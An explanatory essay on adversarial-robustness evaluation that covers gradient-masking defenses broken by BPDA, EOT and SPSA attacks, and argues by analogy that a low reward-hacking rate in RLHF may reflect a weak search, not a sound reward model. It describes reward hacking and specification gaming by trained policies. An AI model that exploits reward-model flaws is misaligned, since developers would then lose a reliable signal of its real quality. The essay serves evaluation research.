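# Weak attacks, obfuscated gradients and what a low reward hacking rate shows

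## What an attack measures, and what a reward model is

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately searched for to make a machine-learning model fail. It is usually a slightly altered version of an input the model handles correctly. In a well-known demonstration, which Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023) reprint in *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, adding noise too faint for a person to notice makes an image classifier label a photograph of a panda "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. Since about 2013, researchers have proposed many defenses against such inputs. They test a defense with an attack, which is a search for adversarial examples, and report the fraction of attempts that fail as the model's robustness. That number depends on how good the search is, and many early evaluations used poor searches.

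Reinforcement learning of language models raises a similar measurement problem. Developers train a model to earn a high score from an automatic judge, which is often another neural network. Some bad outputs also earn a high score, and if the model finds them during training, it learns to produce more of them. Researchers call this reward hacking. As with defenses, how much a low count of such outputs reveals about the judge depends on how thoroughly the training run searched the possible outputs.

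### Attacks on a classifier

Testing a model against small changes to its input requires a definition of "small". *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the usual one, which uses a distance measure $\mathcal{D}$ and a budget $\epsilon$. An altered version $x'$ of a natural input $x$ is an adversarial example if $\mathcal{D}(x, x') \leq \epsilon$ and the model misclassifies $x'$. All the inputs within the budget make up the allowed perturbation set. For images, a common distance is the $\ell_\infty$ norm, which is the largest change to any single pixel value. A budget of 8 on the usual 0-to-255 scale therefore lets an attacker change every pixel by up to 8.

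The budget limits an attack to changes that don't alter the right answer. A picture of a panda still plainly shows a panda afterwards, so any other label is a mistake, and nobody has to inspect the altered picture to know it. Carlini and colleagues concede that such budgets match real threats poorly. They use them anyway because the budgets are precise, and because a model that fails under them will almost certainly fail against less restricted attackers too.

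Attackers also differ in what they know. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's architecture and weights and can compute gradients, which show how the model's loss would respond to a slight change in each pixel. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit inputs and look at outputs. The attacker can still estimate gradients this way, but doing so can take many queries. Mucsányi and colleagues calculate that for a 200-by-200 color image, which consists of 120,000 numbers, estimating a single gradient by nudging each number in turn takes 120,001 queries. Attacking a substitute model takes fewer queries, but the result may not carry over to the target. Carlini and colleagues want defenses to be judged in the white-box setting, following the principle from cryptography that security should not depend on keeping the design secret.

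The standard white-box attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which repeats one update:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{\epsilon}\Big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_x\, \ell(m(x^t), y)\big)\Big)$$

Here $m$ is the classifier, $y$ the correct label, $\ell$ the loss (large when the classifier gives the correct label little probability), and $\alpha$ the step size. The projection $\Pi_\epsilon$ moves any point outside the perturbation set to the nearest point inside. The attacker wants a high loss, so the update moves up the gradient, despite the word "descent" in the method's name.

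Suppose an image has three pixels, with values 100, 150 and 200, and let $\epsilon = 8$ and $\alpha = 3$. After two steps the pixels are 106, 150 and 194, and the gradient is (0.02, −0.5, −0.001). The next step uses only the signs of the gradient, so the first pixel goes up by 3 and the other two go down by 3, which gives 109, 147 and 191. The first pixel is now 9 above its original value and the third is 9 below, so the projection moves them back to 108 and 192. The following step starts from (108, 147, 192).

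The fast gradient sign method, an older attack, takes a single step of size $\epsilon$, so it needs less computation but is generally weaker. Neither method is sure to find the worst input in the set, because the loss has many local peaks and both methods rely entirely on the gradient. If a quirk of a defense had flipped the sign of the −0.001, the update would have moved the third pixel the wrong way by the same 3 units.

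### True risk, measured risk and obscurity

Most of machine learning is concerned with average error, which researchers can easily estimate by running the model on a held-out test set and taking the mean. The estimate may be too high or too low by chance, but it is unbiased and becomes more precise as the test set grows. Random sampling can't reliably estimate worst-case error, because it can miss rare failures. Carlini and colleagues compare a system that never fails with one that fails once in a billion random trials. A million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of catching a failure in the second system, so they would almost certainly not distinguish the two. Someone who deliberately searches for the failure may still find it.

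Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, put this into formulas. Ideally one would want the worst loss over all possible inputs. Computing that would take an exhaustive search, and it would also take knowledge of which inputs are possible and what their correct labels are, which is what the model is supposed to learn in the first place. They settle for the worst loss near each test input:

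$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\sup_{x' \in N_\epsilon(x)} \ell(m_\theta(x'), y)\Big]$$

The parameters of the model are $\theta$, the data distribution is $D$, $N_\epsilon(x)$ is the allowed perturbation set around $x$, and "sup" picks out the largest loss in that set. This is the true adversarial risk. For a large network it is usually intractable, so researchers compute a surrogate:

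$$\hat{L}(\theta, f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[\ell(m_\theta(f(\theta, x, y)), y)\big]$$

The function $f$ is one particular attack, say fifty steps of PGD. It takes the model, an input and its label, and returns one altered input. Uesato and colleagues call the difference the model's obscurity to that attack:

$$\text{Obscurity}(\theta, f) = L(\theta) - \hat{L}(\theta, f)$$

Obscurity is never negative. For each $x$ the attack returns a single point of $N_\epsilon(x)$, and the loss at that point cannot exceed the largest loss in the set. This holds for every input, so it also holds for the average. Any attack that respects the budget therefore gives a lower bound on the true risk. The robust accuracy that researchers report (the share of inputs the classifier still gets right under the attack) is an upper bound on the share it would get right under every allowed attack. Testing on ten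 thousand images instead of a hundred gives a sharper estimate of $\hat{L}$ but does not change the obscurity, which only a better search can reduce.

Suppose a classifier labels 100 images correctly, but for 90 of them, some image within the budget would fool it. A team runs an attack that succeeds on 25 and reports a robust accuracy of 75%, when the true figure is 10%. Counting each mistake as a loss of 1, the true risk is 0.90, the measured risk is 0.25 and the obscurity is 0.65. The team can't see the obscurity in its own results, because a much better classifier with only 25 vulnerable images would also have scored 75% against a perfect attack. If another group then runs an attack that succeeds on 60 images, measured robust accuracy drops to 40% even though the classifier hasn't changed, which shows that the first attack missed at least 35 vulnerable images.

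Uesato and colleagues did this to several published defenses and reduced accuracies as high as 75% to about zero. They also proposed asking, before anyone has a stronger attack, whether the test would have found adversarial inputs if the model had them. Often one can answer this by thinking about how the attack searches. For example, a gradient-based attack on a model with no usable gradients would probably find nothing, whether or not adversarial inputs exist.

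### Reward models and training against them

Nobody can write down a formula for a helpful answer, so developers learn one from comparisons. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the usual construction of a reward model. People, or another AI model, look at a prompt $x$ with two responses and choose the better one. The developers then take a language model, add a small output layer that produces a single number $r_\theta(x, y)$ for a response $y$, and train it to minimize

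$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pair}}(\theta) = -\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x, y_c) - r_\theta(x, y_r)\big)$$

where $y_c$ is the chosen response, $y_r$ the rejected one, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns a difference in scores into a probability of preference. If the chosen response scores 2 points higher, the model gives the human choice a probability of 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. If it scores 2 points lower, the probability is 0.12 and the loss 2.13. Adding 10 to every score changes nothing, because only differences enter.

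The loss also covers only the pairs in the data. For a response unlike any the annotators compared, the network extrapolates a score, and no term in the training objective keeps that score near a sensible value.

Reward can also come from other sources. A process reward model scores each step of a solution instead of the whole response. In mathematics and programming, a program that checks the final answer or runs tests can replace a learned score. Developers also prompt ordinary language models to act as graders. What follows applies to all of these, though they have different kinds of flaws.

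In reinforcement learning the language model under training, which the field calls the policy, writes responses to prompts. The reward model scores them, and an optimizer raises the probability of those that scored well. According to Lambert, most implementations as of 2026 also charge the policy for drifting from a fixed reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the model as it stood before this training began (the base policy). The objective is

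$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim \pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\theta(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of $\log \pi(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ over responses drawn from the policy. It is zero when the two models behave identically, and it grows quickly when the policy favors responses the base policy would almost never write. The weight $\beta$ sets how strongly the training objective penalizes this divergence.

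This objective has an exact optimum, $\pi_\star(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp(r_\theta(x,y)/\beta)$, and the effect of a reward model flaw on it depends on $\beta$. For example, the base policy might produce a worthless response once in a billion attempts, and the reward model might mistakenly score it 5 points above everything else. With $\beta = 1$, the optimum multiplies the response's odds by $e^5$, about 150, which leaves it rarer than one in a million. With $\beta = 0.1$, the same flaw multiplies the odds by $e^{50}$, about $5 \times 10^{21}$, and the optimal policy produces the worthless response almost every time. A real run may also stop far short of the optimum, since the policy is trained only on responses it has sampled.

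Best-of-$n$ sampling applies the same kind of pressure without any training. It draws $n$ responses from the base policy, scores them all and keeps the highest-scoring one. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) compared it with reinforcement learning. The distance of best-of-$n$ from the base policy is $\mathrm{KL} = \log n - (n-1)/n$. This is 1.8 nats (the unit of natural logarithms) for 16 samples, 5.9 for 1,000 and only about 10 for 60,000, so best-of-$n$ stays close to the base policy even when $n$ is very large.

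To see how either method affected real quality, Gao and colleagues needed a gold judge, a better measure of quality than the reward model's score. Human labels were too expensive in the quantity needed, so they used a reward model of 6 billion parameters in place of people and trained smaller reward models on the comparisons it labeled. As they optimized against a small model, its score kept climbing, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. They class this as a special case of reward hacking and list adversarial robustness as a closely related field. They also warn that their policies were too weak to actively manipulate a reward model, and that the trends they measured might not hold for more capable ones. Policies in 2026 are far more capable than the GPT-3 models they used.

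Reward hacking is gaining reward through flaws in the reward signal without doing what the reward was meant to measure. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a student who is rewarded for good homework and copies a classmate's answers, learning none of the material. It also describes a robot arm that was meant to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The designers rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face, so the arm flipped the block over instead of stacking it.

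### The same gap in a reward

*Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) defines an adversarial example for a reward model as a response that gets a high score although it is of low quality and unlike the responses the reward model was trained on. In the paper's test, an attack succeeds if it produces two responses to a prompt that the reward model and the gold judge rank in opposite orders.

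The analogy with attacks on images is imperfect. An attack on a reward model can use any response the policy could write, rather than only small changes to a labeled image. Without a limit on the size of the change, there is no guarantee that the correct answer stays the same, so someone has to judge each suspicious response. Uesato and colleagues avoided this difficulty by staying close to labeled images.

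Suppose a reward model scores some bad response above every good one on 90 of 100 prompts. A team trains a policy against it with a KL penalty, samples one response per prompt at the end, and finds that 25 are hacks. The reward is sound on only 10 of the other 75 prompts, though the team might conclude that it is sound on all of them. On the remaining 65, a bad response exists that would have scored higher than anything the policy wrote, but the run never sampled it, so no update raised its probability. With a shorter run or a larger KL coefficient $\beta$, the team might have found only 2 hacks and reported a 2% hacking rate for the same reward model.

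The hacking rate measures how often one detector flags hacks by one policy, while exploitability is a property of the reward that depends on whether bad, high-scoring outputs exist and how much search it takes to reach them. In the notation above, the training run plays the role of the attack $f$. It is an odd attack because, unlike PGD, it doesn't search directly for the model's mistakes. It optimizes reward, so it finds mistakes only when they increase reward, and it is penalized for moving far from its starting point. The bound is also looser than in the image case, because missed hacks lower the measured rate further and false alarms raise it.

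Developers still rely on this kind of evidence. Bukharin and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the only known reliable way to quantify a reward model's robustness had so far been to measure how long reinforcement learning can continue before hacking appears. That measurement depends on the particular search used. Krakovna and colleagues noted in 2020 that a very good learning algorithm may find an intricate loophole that a poorer one misses. An ordinary training run can produce almost no hacking whether the reward model has no serious flaws or has flaws on 90 prompts out of 100, so a low hacking rate could reflect either a sound reward or a weak search.

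## How defenses hid their gradients and how attacks got around it

The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a major machine-learning conference, accepted nine papers for its 2018 meeting that reported robustness to white-box attackers without proving it mathematically. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) retested all nine defenses. Athalye and colleagues explained in a conference talk that they first reproduced the published figures with the original attacks. They then attacked each defense with full knowledge of how it worked. An attack designed this way, after the defense is fixed, is called an adaptive attack. Accuracy fell to 9% or less for six of the defenses and to 55% for a seventh. The new attacks stayed within the budgets that the original papers had set, so the lower figures came from better searching.

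All seven defenses had the same weakness, which was that they gave attacks such as PGD useless gradients. This is generally called gradient masking. It can arise by accident during training, if the network ends up with gradients that point the wrong way. Athalye and colleagues use "obfuscated gradients" for the narrower case in which the design of the defense makes masking unavoidable. They found three kinds: shattered gradients, which are missing or incorrect; stochastic gradients, which change at random between evaluations; and vanishing or exploding gradients, which become extremely small or large in a very deep computation.

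### Shattered gradients and a substitute for the backward pass

Many defenses put a preprocessing step $g$ in front of an ordinary classifier $f$ and output $f(g(x))$. The step is meant to remove the attacker's changes and otherwise leave the picture nearly unchanged, so $g(x) \approx x$. Gradients shatter when $g$ contains an operation with no useful derivative, such as rounding.

Suppose $g$ rounds every pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, to the nearest of eight evenly spaced levels. A pixel at 0.48 becomes 3/7, or about 0.43. At 0.481 it still becomes 3/7, so the derivative is zero and PGD leaves the pixel unchanged. The same is true of nearly every other pixel, so the attack returns the original image and the tester counts a success for the defense. But a change of 0.031, the usual budget of 8 steps out of 256, would move this pixel past 0.5, and it would round to 4/7. The classifier's input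 would then change by 0.14, more than four times the attacker's change to the pixel.

Athalye and colleagues repaired the gradient with a technique they named Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation, or BPDA. Software computes a gradient in two passes. The forward pass runs the image through the network to get the output, and the backward pass multiplies the derivatives of the layers together, from the output back to the pixels. BPDA leaves the forward pass alone. On the backward pass it treats $g$ as the function that returns its input unchanged, whose derivative is 1:

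$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\big|_{x=\hat{x}} \;\approx\; \nabla_x f(x)\big|_{x=g(\hat{x})}$$

The attacker preprocesses the current image, computes the plain classifier's gradient at the result, and uses that gradient to update the unprocessed image. Each update is only approximate, so the attack needs more steps than usual, but it can still reach an adversarial example.

The technique also works on a middle layer that is nothing like the identity function. The attacker finds a differentiable function close to that layer and uses it only on the backward pass. Using the substitute on both passes is simpler, but the attacker is then optimizing against a slightly different network from the one under test. Athalye and colleagues found that this was many times less effective against one defense and did not work at all against another.

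One ICLR paper proposed five image transformations as defenses: cropping and rescaling, reducing the color depth, JPEG compression, deleting pixels and smoothly filling them in, and rebuilding the picture from patches of clean images. In the paper's own tests, the strongest versions had over 60% accuracy. Athalye and colleagues needed only BPDA with the identity function to break color reduction and JPEG compression. Against the fill-in and patchwork methods, which are also random, they combined it with the averaging described below. Accuracy fell to 0%. These attacks were targeted, meaning the attacker picked a wrong label at random and had to produce that exact label, and they succeeded on every image.

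Gradients can also shatter where every operation has a derivative. Another of the nine papers studied local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), a statistic computed from the distances between an image and its nearest neighbors inside the network. Adversarial images tended to have high LID, so the statistic could serve as a detector, although its designers didn't propose it as a defense. Its designers tried to attack it by penalizing high LID during the search, but the attack never succeeded, because the gradient was computed for the image's current neighbors and those changed as the image moved. Athalye and colleagues got around this by ignoring the detector and searching for images that the classifier got wrong with high confidence. The detector passed 97% of those as normal, compared with 98% of untouched images.

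### Thermometer encoding from start to finish

Buckman, Roy and colleagues (2018), in *Thermometer Encoding*, replaced each pixel value with a row of zeros and ones. With $l$ levels, the entries of the row are

$$\tau(x)_k = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } x > k/l \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad k = 1, \dots, l$$

With ten levels, a pixel value of 0.69 becomes 1111110000 because it exceeds the six thresholds from 0.1 to 0.6, and a value of 0.71 becomes 1111111000. The motivation was a theory that adversarial examples exist because networks respond too linearly, so that many tiny pixel changes add up to a large change in the output. A tiny change to a pixel doesn't alter its thermometer code unless the value crosses a threshold.

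For the same reason, an attacker can't run PGD on the pixels, so Buckman and colleagues built their own attack, which searches over the codes. They tested it on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small color photographs in ten classes, with a budget of 0.031. A network protected only by the encoding kept 50% accuracy. They then added adversarial training, in which the developer generates attacks during training and teaches the network to classify the results correctly. Using seven steps of their own attack in training, they reached 79.16% accuracy, compared with a previous best that they reported as 50.00%.

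Athalye and colleagues applied BPDA with this smooth substitute:

$$\hat{\tau}(x)_k = \min\big(\max(x - k/l,\, 0),\, 1\big)$$

For the pixel at 0.69, the substitute gives 0.59, 0.49, 0.39, 0.29, 0.19 and 0.09, followed by four zeros. The first six entries rise one for one with the pixel and the last four don't change, so the estimated gradient for the pixel is the sum of the loss derivatives with respect to the first six, which ordinary backpropagation through the classifier computes. Rounding the substitute's values up recovers the code. Their paper says that rounding down does, but that would turn them all into zeros. The attack should be unaffected, since the forward pass uses the real encoding.

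If that sum is +0.4, PGD moves the pixel up by one step, perhaps 0.005. The code hasn't changed, and an exact gradient would have been zero, but the estimate is still positive, so the pixel goes up again. On the third step it reaches 0.705 and the code gains a seventh 1. The forward pass now runs on a different input, and the pixel has moved 0.015 of the 0.031 it is allowed.

This attack reduced the accuracy of the network without adversarial training to 1% at a budget of 0.015 and to 0% at 0.031, where the original attack had left 50%. An ordinary undefended network does no worse, so the encoding had given no measurable protection.

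Athalye and colleagues also attacked the adversarially trained version. They reproduced the 80% accuracy with the original attack but got 30% with BPDA. Adversarial training without thermometer encoding keeps about 47% at the same budget, so the encoding had made the network less robust. They attribute this to training on examples from the weak attack, since the network learned to resist only that attack. The weak attack therefore inflated the measured accuracy by 50 points and also made the network worse when used for training.

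### Random gradients and averaging over the randomness

A defense can also make its own behavior random, so that the attacker faces a slightly different network each time. On every evaluation, stochastic activation pruning randomly switches off neurons in each layer, with odds that depend on how active they are, and scales up the rest. Another ICLR defense randomizes the input instead. It resizes each 299-by-299 image to a random size of up to 330 pixels, then places it at a random position in a 331-by-331 frame of zeros.

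A gradient computed for one random draw is correct for that draw but may be misleading for the next. Suppose the gradient for some pixel is normally distributed across draws, with a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 1. A single draw then has the right sign 54% of the time. Averaging 10 draws raises this to 62%, and averaging 100 raises it to 84%. The original test of stochastic activation pruning used an attack that took one step based on one draw, so for pixels like this one the attack chose the right direction little more often than chance.

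The remedy, Expectation over Transformation (EOT), is to attack the average behavior. If $t$ stands for a random transformation drawn from a distribution $T$, then

$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\big[f(t(x))\big] \;=\; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\big[\nabla_x f(t(x))\big] \;\approx\; \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \nabla_x f(t_i(x))$$

The equality holds because the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, and the attacker estimates that average from $k$ fresh draws at each step. Against stochastic activation pruning, ten draws were enough. Athalye and colleagues also had to fix a division by numbers close to zero that made the gradients explode. Accuracy fell to 9% at a budget of 0.015 and to 0% at 0.031. Even when an adversarial image had to fool the network ten times out of ten, accuracy at the larger budget was below 10%.

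The designers of the resizing defense had considered a similar attack. Their strongest test averaged over 21 fixed combinations of size and position and left 32.8% accuracy. They dismissed a larger attack as "computationally impossible". Running through all 12,528 possible combinations at every step would take a lot of computation, but EOT only has to sample from them. The search could also overfit to the 21 fixed patterns, finding an image that fooled those but failed on the other 12,507. With fresh draws at every step, Athalye and colleagues reduced accuracy to 0.0%, again with a targeted attack that succeeded on every image under the ten-out-of-ten rule.

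### Vanishing gradients and a change of variables

*PixelDefend* (Song et al., 2017) observed that a generative model, a network trained to estimate how likely a picture is, assigns low probabilities to adversarial images. Its defense moves a suspicious image back toward more probable ones before classifying it. It goes through the image one color value at a time and sets each to the most probable value within 16 steps of the original, given the values already set. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 color values, so the defense makes 3,072 of these decisions in sequence.

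To send a gradient back through this chain, an attacker has to treat it as one very deep network. If each of the 3,072 stages multiplied the gradient by 0.99, less than one part in ten trillion would reach the start, and if each multiplied it by 1.01, it would grow almost twenty-trillion-fold. Song and colleagues had this problem when they tried to attack the whole system. They spent about 10 hours generating 100 attack images, which came out identical to the originals. They took this as evidence that adversarial examples against the combined system are hard to find, though they released their code and invited others to try.

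When an attack returns an image unchanged, its search never started, so the result is not evidence that the defense is robust. Athalye and colleagues attacked PixelDefend by treating its purification step as the identity on the backward pass, which reduced accuracy from the published 46% to 9%. Combining PixelDefend with adversarial training gave no more robustness than adversarial training alone.

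They also describe a more direct way around a long optimization loop. Suppose the defense computes $f(g(x))$, where $g$ runs the loop to move an image onto some set of realistic images. The attacker looks for a differentiable function $h$ whose outputs already lie in that set, so that $g(h(z)) = h(z)$ for every $z$. The attacker then writes the attack image as $x = h(z)$ and searches over $z$. Since $g$ doesn't change these images, the attacker only needs the gradient of $f(h(z))$, which passes through $h$ once.

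Defense-GAN, a method its designers tested on the handwritten digits of the MNIST dataset, shows both how this works and where it can fail. It uses a generator $G$, a network that turns a short list of numbers $z$ into a realistic digit. To classify an image, the defense runs gradient descent to find the $z$ whose digit $G(z)$ lies closest to the image, and classifies that digit instead. The generator itself can serve as $h$, so Athalye and colleagues minimized

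$$\|G(z) - x\|_2^2 + c \cdot \ell(G(z))$$

The first term keeps the generated digit close to the real image $x$, $\ell$ is low when the classifier gets the digit wrong, and $c$ sets the balance between the two. The search ran for 50,000 steps per image, which took under a minute, and it always succeeded. The average change was only 1.46 times the size needed to fool an undefended classifier.

These images would beat a perfect version of Defense-GAN, but most did not beat the real one. It was protected by a defect in its gradient descent, which doesn't reliably find the closest digit and so moved the adversarial digits to slightly different ones that the classifier got right. Athalye and colleagues fell back on BPDA, which succeeded 45% of the time and left 55% accuracy, and one of them presented the rest as a challenge to other researchers.

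Jalal, Ilyas and colleagues (2017), in *The Robust Manifold Defense*, met the challenge in a 2019 revision of their paper. They searched over $z$ as before, but added random noise to the generated digit and averaged over it:

$$\hat{z} = \arg\max_{z}\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\Big[\mathcal{L}\Big(f\Big(G(z) + \tfrac{\sigma \tau}{\|\tau\|_2}\Big),\, y\Big)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \tfrac{1}{784}\|G(z) - x\|_2 \le 0.0051$$

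Here $\tau$ is random noise, $\sigma$ is its size, $\mathcal{L}$ is the margin by which the best wrong label beats the correct label $y$, and 784 is the number of pixels. A digit that scores well here stays misclassified when the imprecise descent shifts it slightly. Accuracy dropped to 3% with a budget no larger than the average change in the earlier attack, and to 5% with the settings that Defense-GAN's designers had recommended. The earlier figure of 55% had been taken as partial robustness for a year, but nearly all of it was due to hidden gradients.

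### The nine methods and the control

The table gives the accuracy of each method on its own under the attacks of Athalye and colleagues. Several of the original papers also tested their methods combined with adversarial training. The rows don't form a ranking because the datasets differ greatly in difficulty, from MNIST, the easiest, to ImageNet, the hardest, which has large photographs in a thousand classes.

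| Method | Gradient problem | Dataset | Budget | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Shattered | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 ($\ell_\infty$) | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | Shattered | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 ($\ell_\infty$) | 5% |
| Input transformations | Shattered, some also random | ImageNet | 0.005 ($\ell_2$) | 0% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | Random | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 ($\ell_\infty$) | 0% |
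| Random resizing and padding | Random | ImageNet | 0.031 ($\ell_\infty$) | 0% |
| PixelDefend | Vanishing | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 ($\ell_\infty$) | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | Vanishing | MNIST | 0.005 ($\ell_2$) | 55% |
| Adversarial training | None found | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 ($\ell_\infty$) | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | None found | CIFAR-10 | 0.015 ($\ell_\infty$) | 15% |

The last two rows suggest that a determined attacker cannot break every defense, so the results do tell us something about individual defenses. Adversarial training, in the form Aleksander Madry and colleagues gave it, serves as a control. It trains the network to minimize the adversarial risk $L(\theta)$ and uses PGD to approximate the worst case at each training step. It adds no rounding, randomness or long loop. The attacks of Athalye and colleagues succeeded on about half of the images, as Madry's own tests had, and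 could not push accuracy below the published claim. However, the method was hard to scale to ImageNet, and training against $\ell_\infty$ changes gives only limited protection against changes measured in other ways.

Cascade adversarial training, which takes less compute than standard adversarial training, also held up. Its paper had used a strong attack and reported only 16% accuracy at a budget of 0.015. The thermometer encoding paper had reported 50% at twice that budget for the encoding alone, but under BPDA it kept only 1% at 0.015. A reader comparing the two abstracts would have wrongly ranked thermometer encoding far ahead.

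### Searching without gradients

Uesato and colleagues reached similar conclusions independently in the same year. Instead of repairing a broken gradient, their main attack does without one. It uses simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA), an optimization method from 1992. The attacker wants to lower the margin

$$J(x) = m(x)_{y} - \max_{j \neq y} m(x)_j$$

which is the classifier's score for the correct label minus its highest score for any other. A negative margin means a wrong answer. To find out which way to move, the attacker draws random vectors $v_1, \dots, v_n$ with every entry either +1 or −1, shifts all the pixels at once by $\delta v_i$ and then by $-\delta v_i$, and compares the margins:

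$$\hat{g} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{J(x + \delta v_i) - J(x - \delta v_i)}{2\delta}\; v_i$$

The image then moves against $\hat{g}$, and a projection brings it back within the budget.

If an image has two pixels, and the margin rises by 3 for each unit of the first and falls by 1 for each unit of the second, the true gradient is (3, −1). The vector (1, 1) gives a slope of 2 and the estimate (2, 2). The vector (1, −1) gives a slope of 4 and the estimate (4, −4). The average of the two estimates is (3, −1), which matches the true gradient. In a real image thousands of pixels change together, so each estimate is very noisy and $n$ has to be large.

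SPSA moves the input by a finite distance $\delta$, so it can detect changes that an exact gradient misses. In the rounding example, $\delta = 0.03$ moves the pixel at 0.48 to 0.51 and 0.45, which round to different levels, so the classifier's margin may change. The depth of a computation also doesn't matter, since SPSA only needs the output.

This attack can take a lot of computation. Uesato and colleagues used batches of 8,192 and up to 100 steps, which can mean more than 800,000 runs of the network for one image, though many attacks finished in under ten steps. They also tried smaller batches against an undefended network, using 100 ImageNet images and a perturbation budget of 2 out of 255. The network kept 29% accuracy with batches of 256, 2% with batches of 2,048, and 0% with batches of 8,192. An evaluation that used only the smallest batch would have overstated the network's robust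 accuracy by 29 percentage points.

SPSA cut the accuracy of a JPEG-compression defense on ImageNet from 15% to 0%, and of PixelDefend on CIFAR-10 from 75% to below 10%. Averaging over the randomness, a method Athalye and colleagues also used, cut the accuracy of random resizing and padding from 36% to under 1%.

Uesato and colleagues also broke a defense that didn't obfuscate its gradients, a denoising network that had won a 2017 competition for defenses. Its designers' "white-box" test generated adversarial images against the classifier without the denoiser and then fed them to the two together, so it never attacked the full system. When Uesato and colleagues replicated that test, the defense scored 75%. The full system is differentiable from end to end, so they ran ordinary PGD on it, and accuracy fell to 0%.

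Uesato and colleagues also tested the generative model behind PixelDefend as a detector, which rejects any image to which the model assigns too low a probability. With a threshold that wrongly rejected 1% of normal images, it caught 99.7% of adversarial images from a PGD attack that wasn't designed to evade it. They then added the image's improbability to the quantity the attack minimizes. The detector caught none of the new adversarial images, which were misclassified and had a higher probability under the model than the original photographs.

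The two papers start from different figures for PixelDefend because they tested different versions against different attacks. Athalye and colleagues took their 46% from Song and colleagues, who measured it on an ordinary classifier under their strongest attack. Uesato and colleagues wrote their own version, with gradient descent in place of the value-by-value procedure, and got 75% against a one-step attack transferred from the undefended classifier. They were able to test it on only 100 images and warn that exact values may differ. Still, an attack using a repaired gradient and a search using no gradient both reduced accuracy to around 10%, so neither result is likely to be an accident of its method.

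The adversarially trained network kept 51% accuracy under SPSA and 47% under PGD, and SPSA succeeded where PGD had failed on only 0.2% of images. If the network had been masking its gradients, SPSA, which doesn't use them, should have found many adversarial examples that PGD missed. Uesato and colleagues rightly call this result "far from conclusive", since both attacks could have missed the same adversarial examples, but it is still much better evidence than a high score against one attack.

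### Five warning signs and what they miss

Athalye and colleagues list five results that should not occur if an attack is working properly. Any one of them would be a reason to distrust the attack, even if no one has found a better one yet.

1. One-step attacks do better than iterative ones. Many small steps allow a more careful search than a single large step, so an iterative attack that does worse has probably become stuck.
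2. Black-box attacks do better than white-box ones. A white-box attacker has everything a black-box attacker has, plus the gradients. If the extra information makes the attack worse, the gradients are misleading.
3. An attack with no limit on the size of the change fails on some images. Such an attacker could replace a picture of a dog with a picture of a truck, so the success rate should be 100%.
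4. Random sampling finds adversarial examples where a gradient attack finds none. Trying 100,000 or more random points within the budget is a crude search, and a working gradient attack should beat it.
5. A larger budget doesn't raise the success rate. Every image that the smaller budget allows is also available under the larger one, along with many more.

Some of the original ICLR papers contained such results. Buckman and colleagues' white-box attack left accuracy at 80%, but a black-box attack, using adversarial images made on a different model, cut it to 67%. The Defense-GAN paper reported an attack with no limit on how much it could change an image, which succeeded on 30% of images for the weakest model and under 5% for the strongest. Both results show a broken attack, but they were published as measurements of robustness.

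Other researchers soon began to claim that a defense with none of the list's five signs could not owe its robustness to masked gradients, although Athalye and colleagues had warned that the signs might not cover every case. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) presents a counterexample, parametric noise injection, which shows none of the five signs but owes its robustness to masked gradients. This defense adds random noise to a network's weights or activations, and the network learns during training how much noise to use.

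Popovic and colleagues adversarially trained networks with and without this noise on 100 ImageNet classes. Against ten-step PGD with a budget of 4 out of 255, the network without noise kept 50.9% accuracy and one version with noise kept 60.6%. When PGD averaged its gradients over 25 draws of the noise, the noisy network's accuracy fell to 44.5%, below that of the network without noise. All 16 noisy networks they tested, across two architectures, did better than their counterparts without noise under plain PGD but worse once the attack averaged its gradients.

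The checklist probably misses the noise because the noise weakens attacks without stopping them. Against the network in the example, ten-step PGD was still stronger than a one-step attack, which left 71.2%. The five signs detect attacks that fail badly enough to produce absurd results, but an attack that is ten or fifteen points too weak can show none of them. Popovic and colleagues recommend adding an averaged attack to the list, but say it may still miss some cases.

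A tester who runs several attacks can also overstate a defense's robustness by reporting only the most successful one. Suppose one attack fools a classifier on half of the images and a second attack fools it on the other half. Either attack alone gives 50% robust accuracy, although every image has a known adversarial example. Athalye and colleagues recommend taking the worst result for each image before averaging, which gives 0%. They also reject limits on the attacker's computing time, because in their view a defense is no more robust if an adversarial example takes ten seconds to find instead of one.

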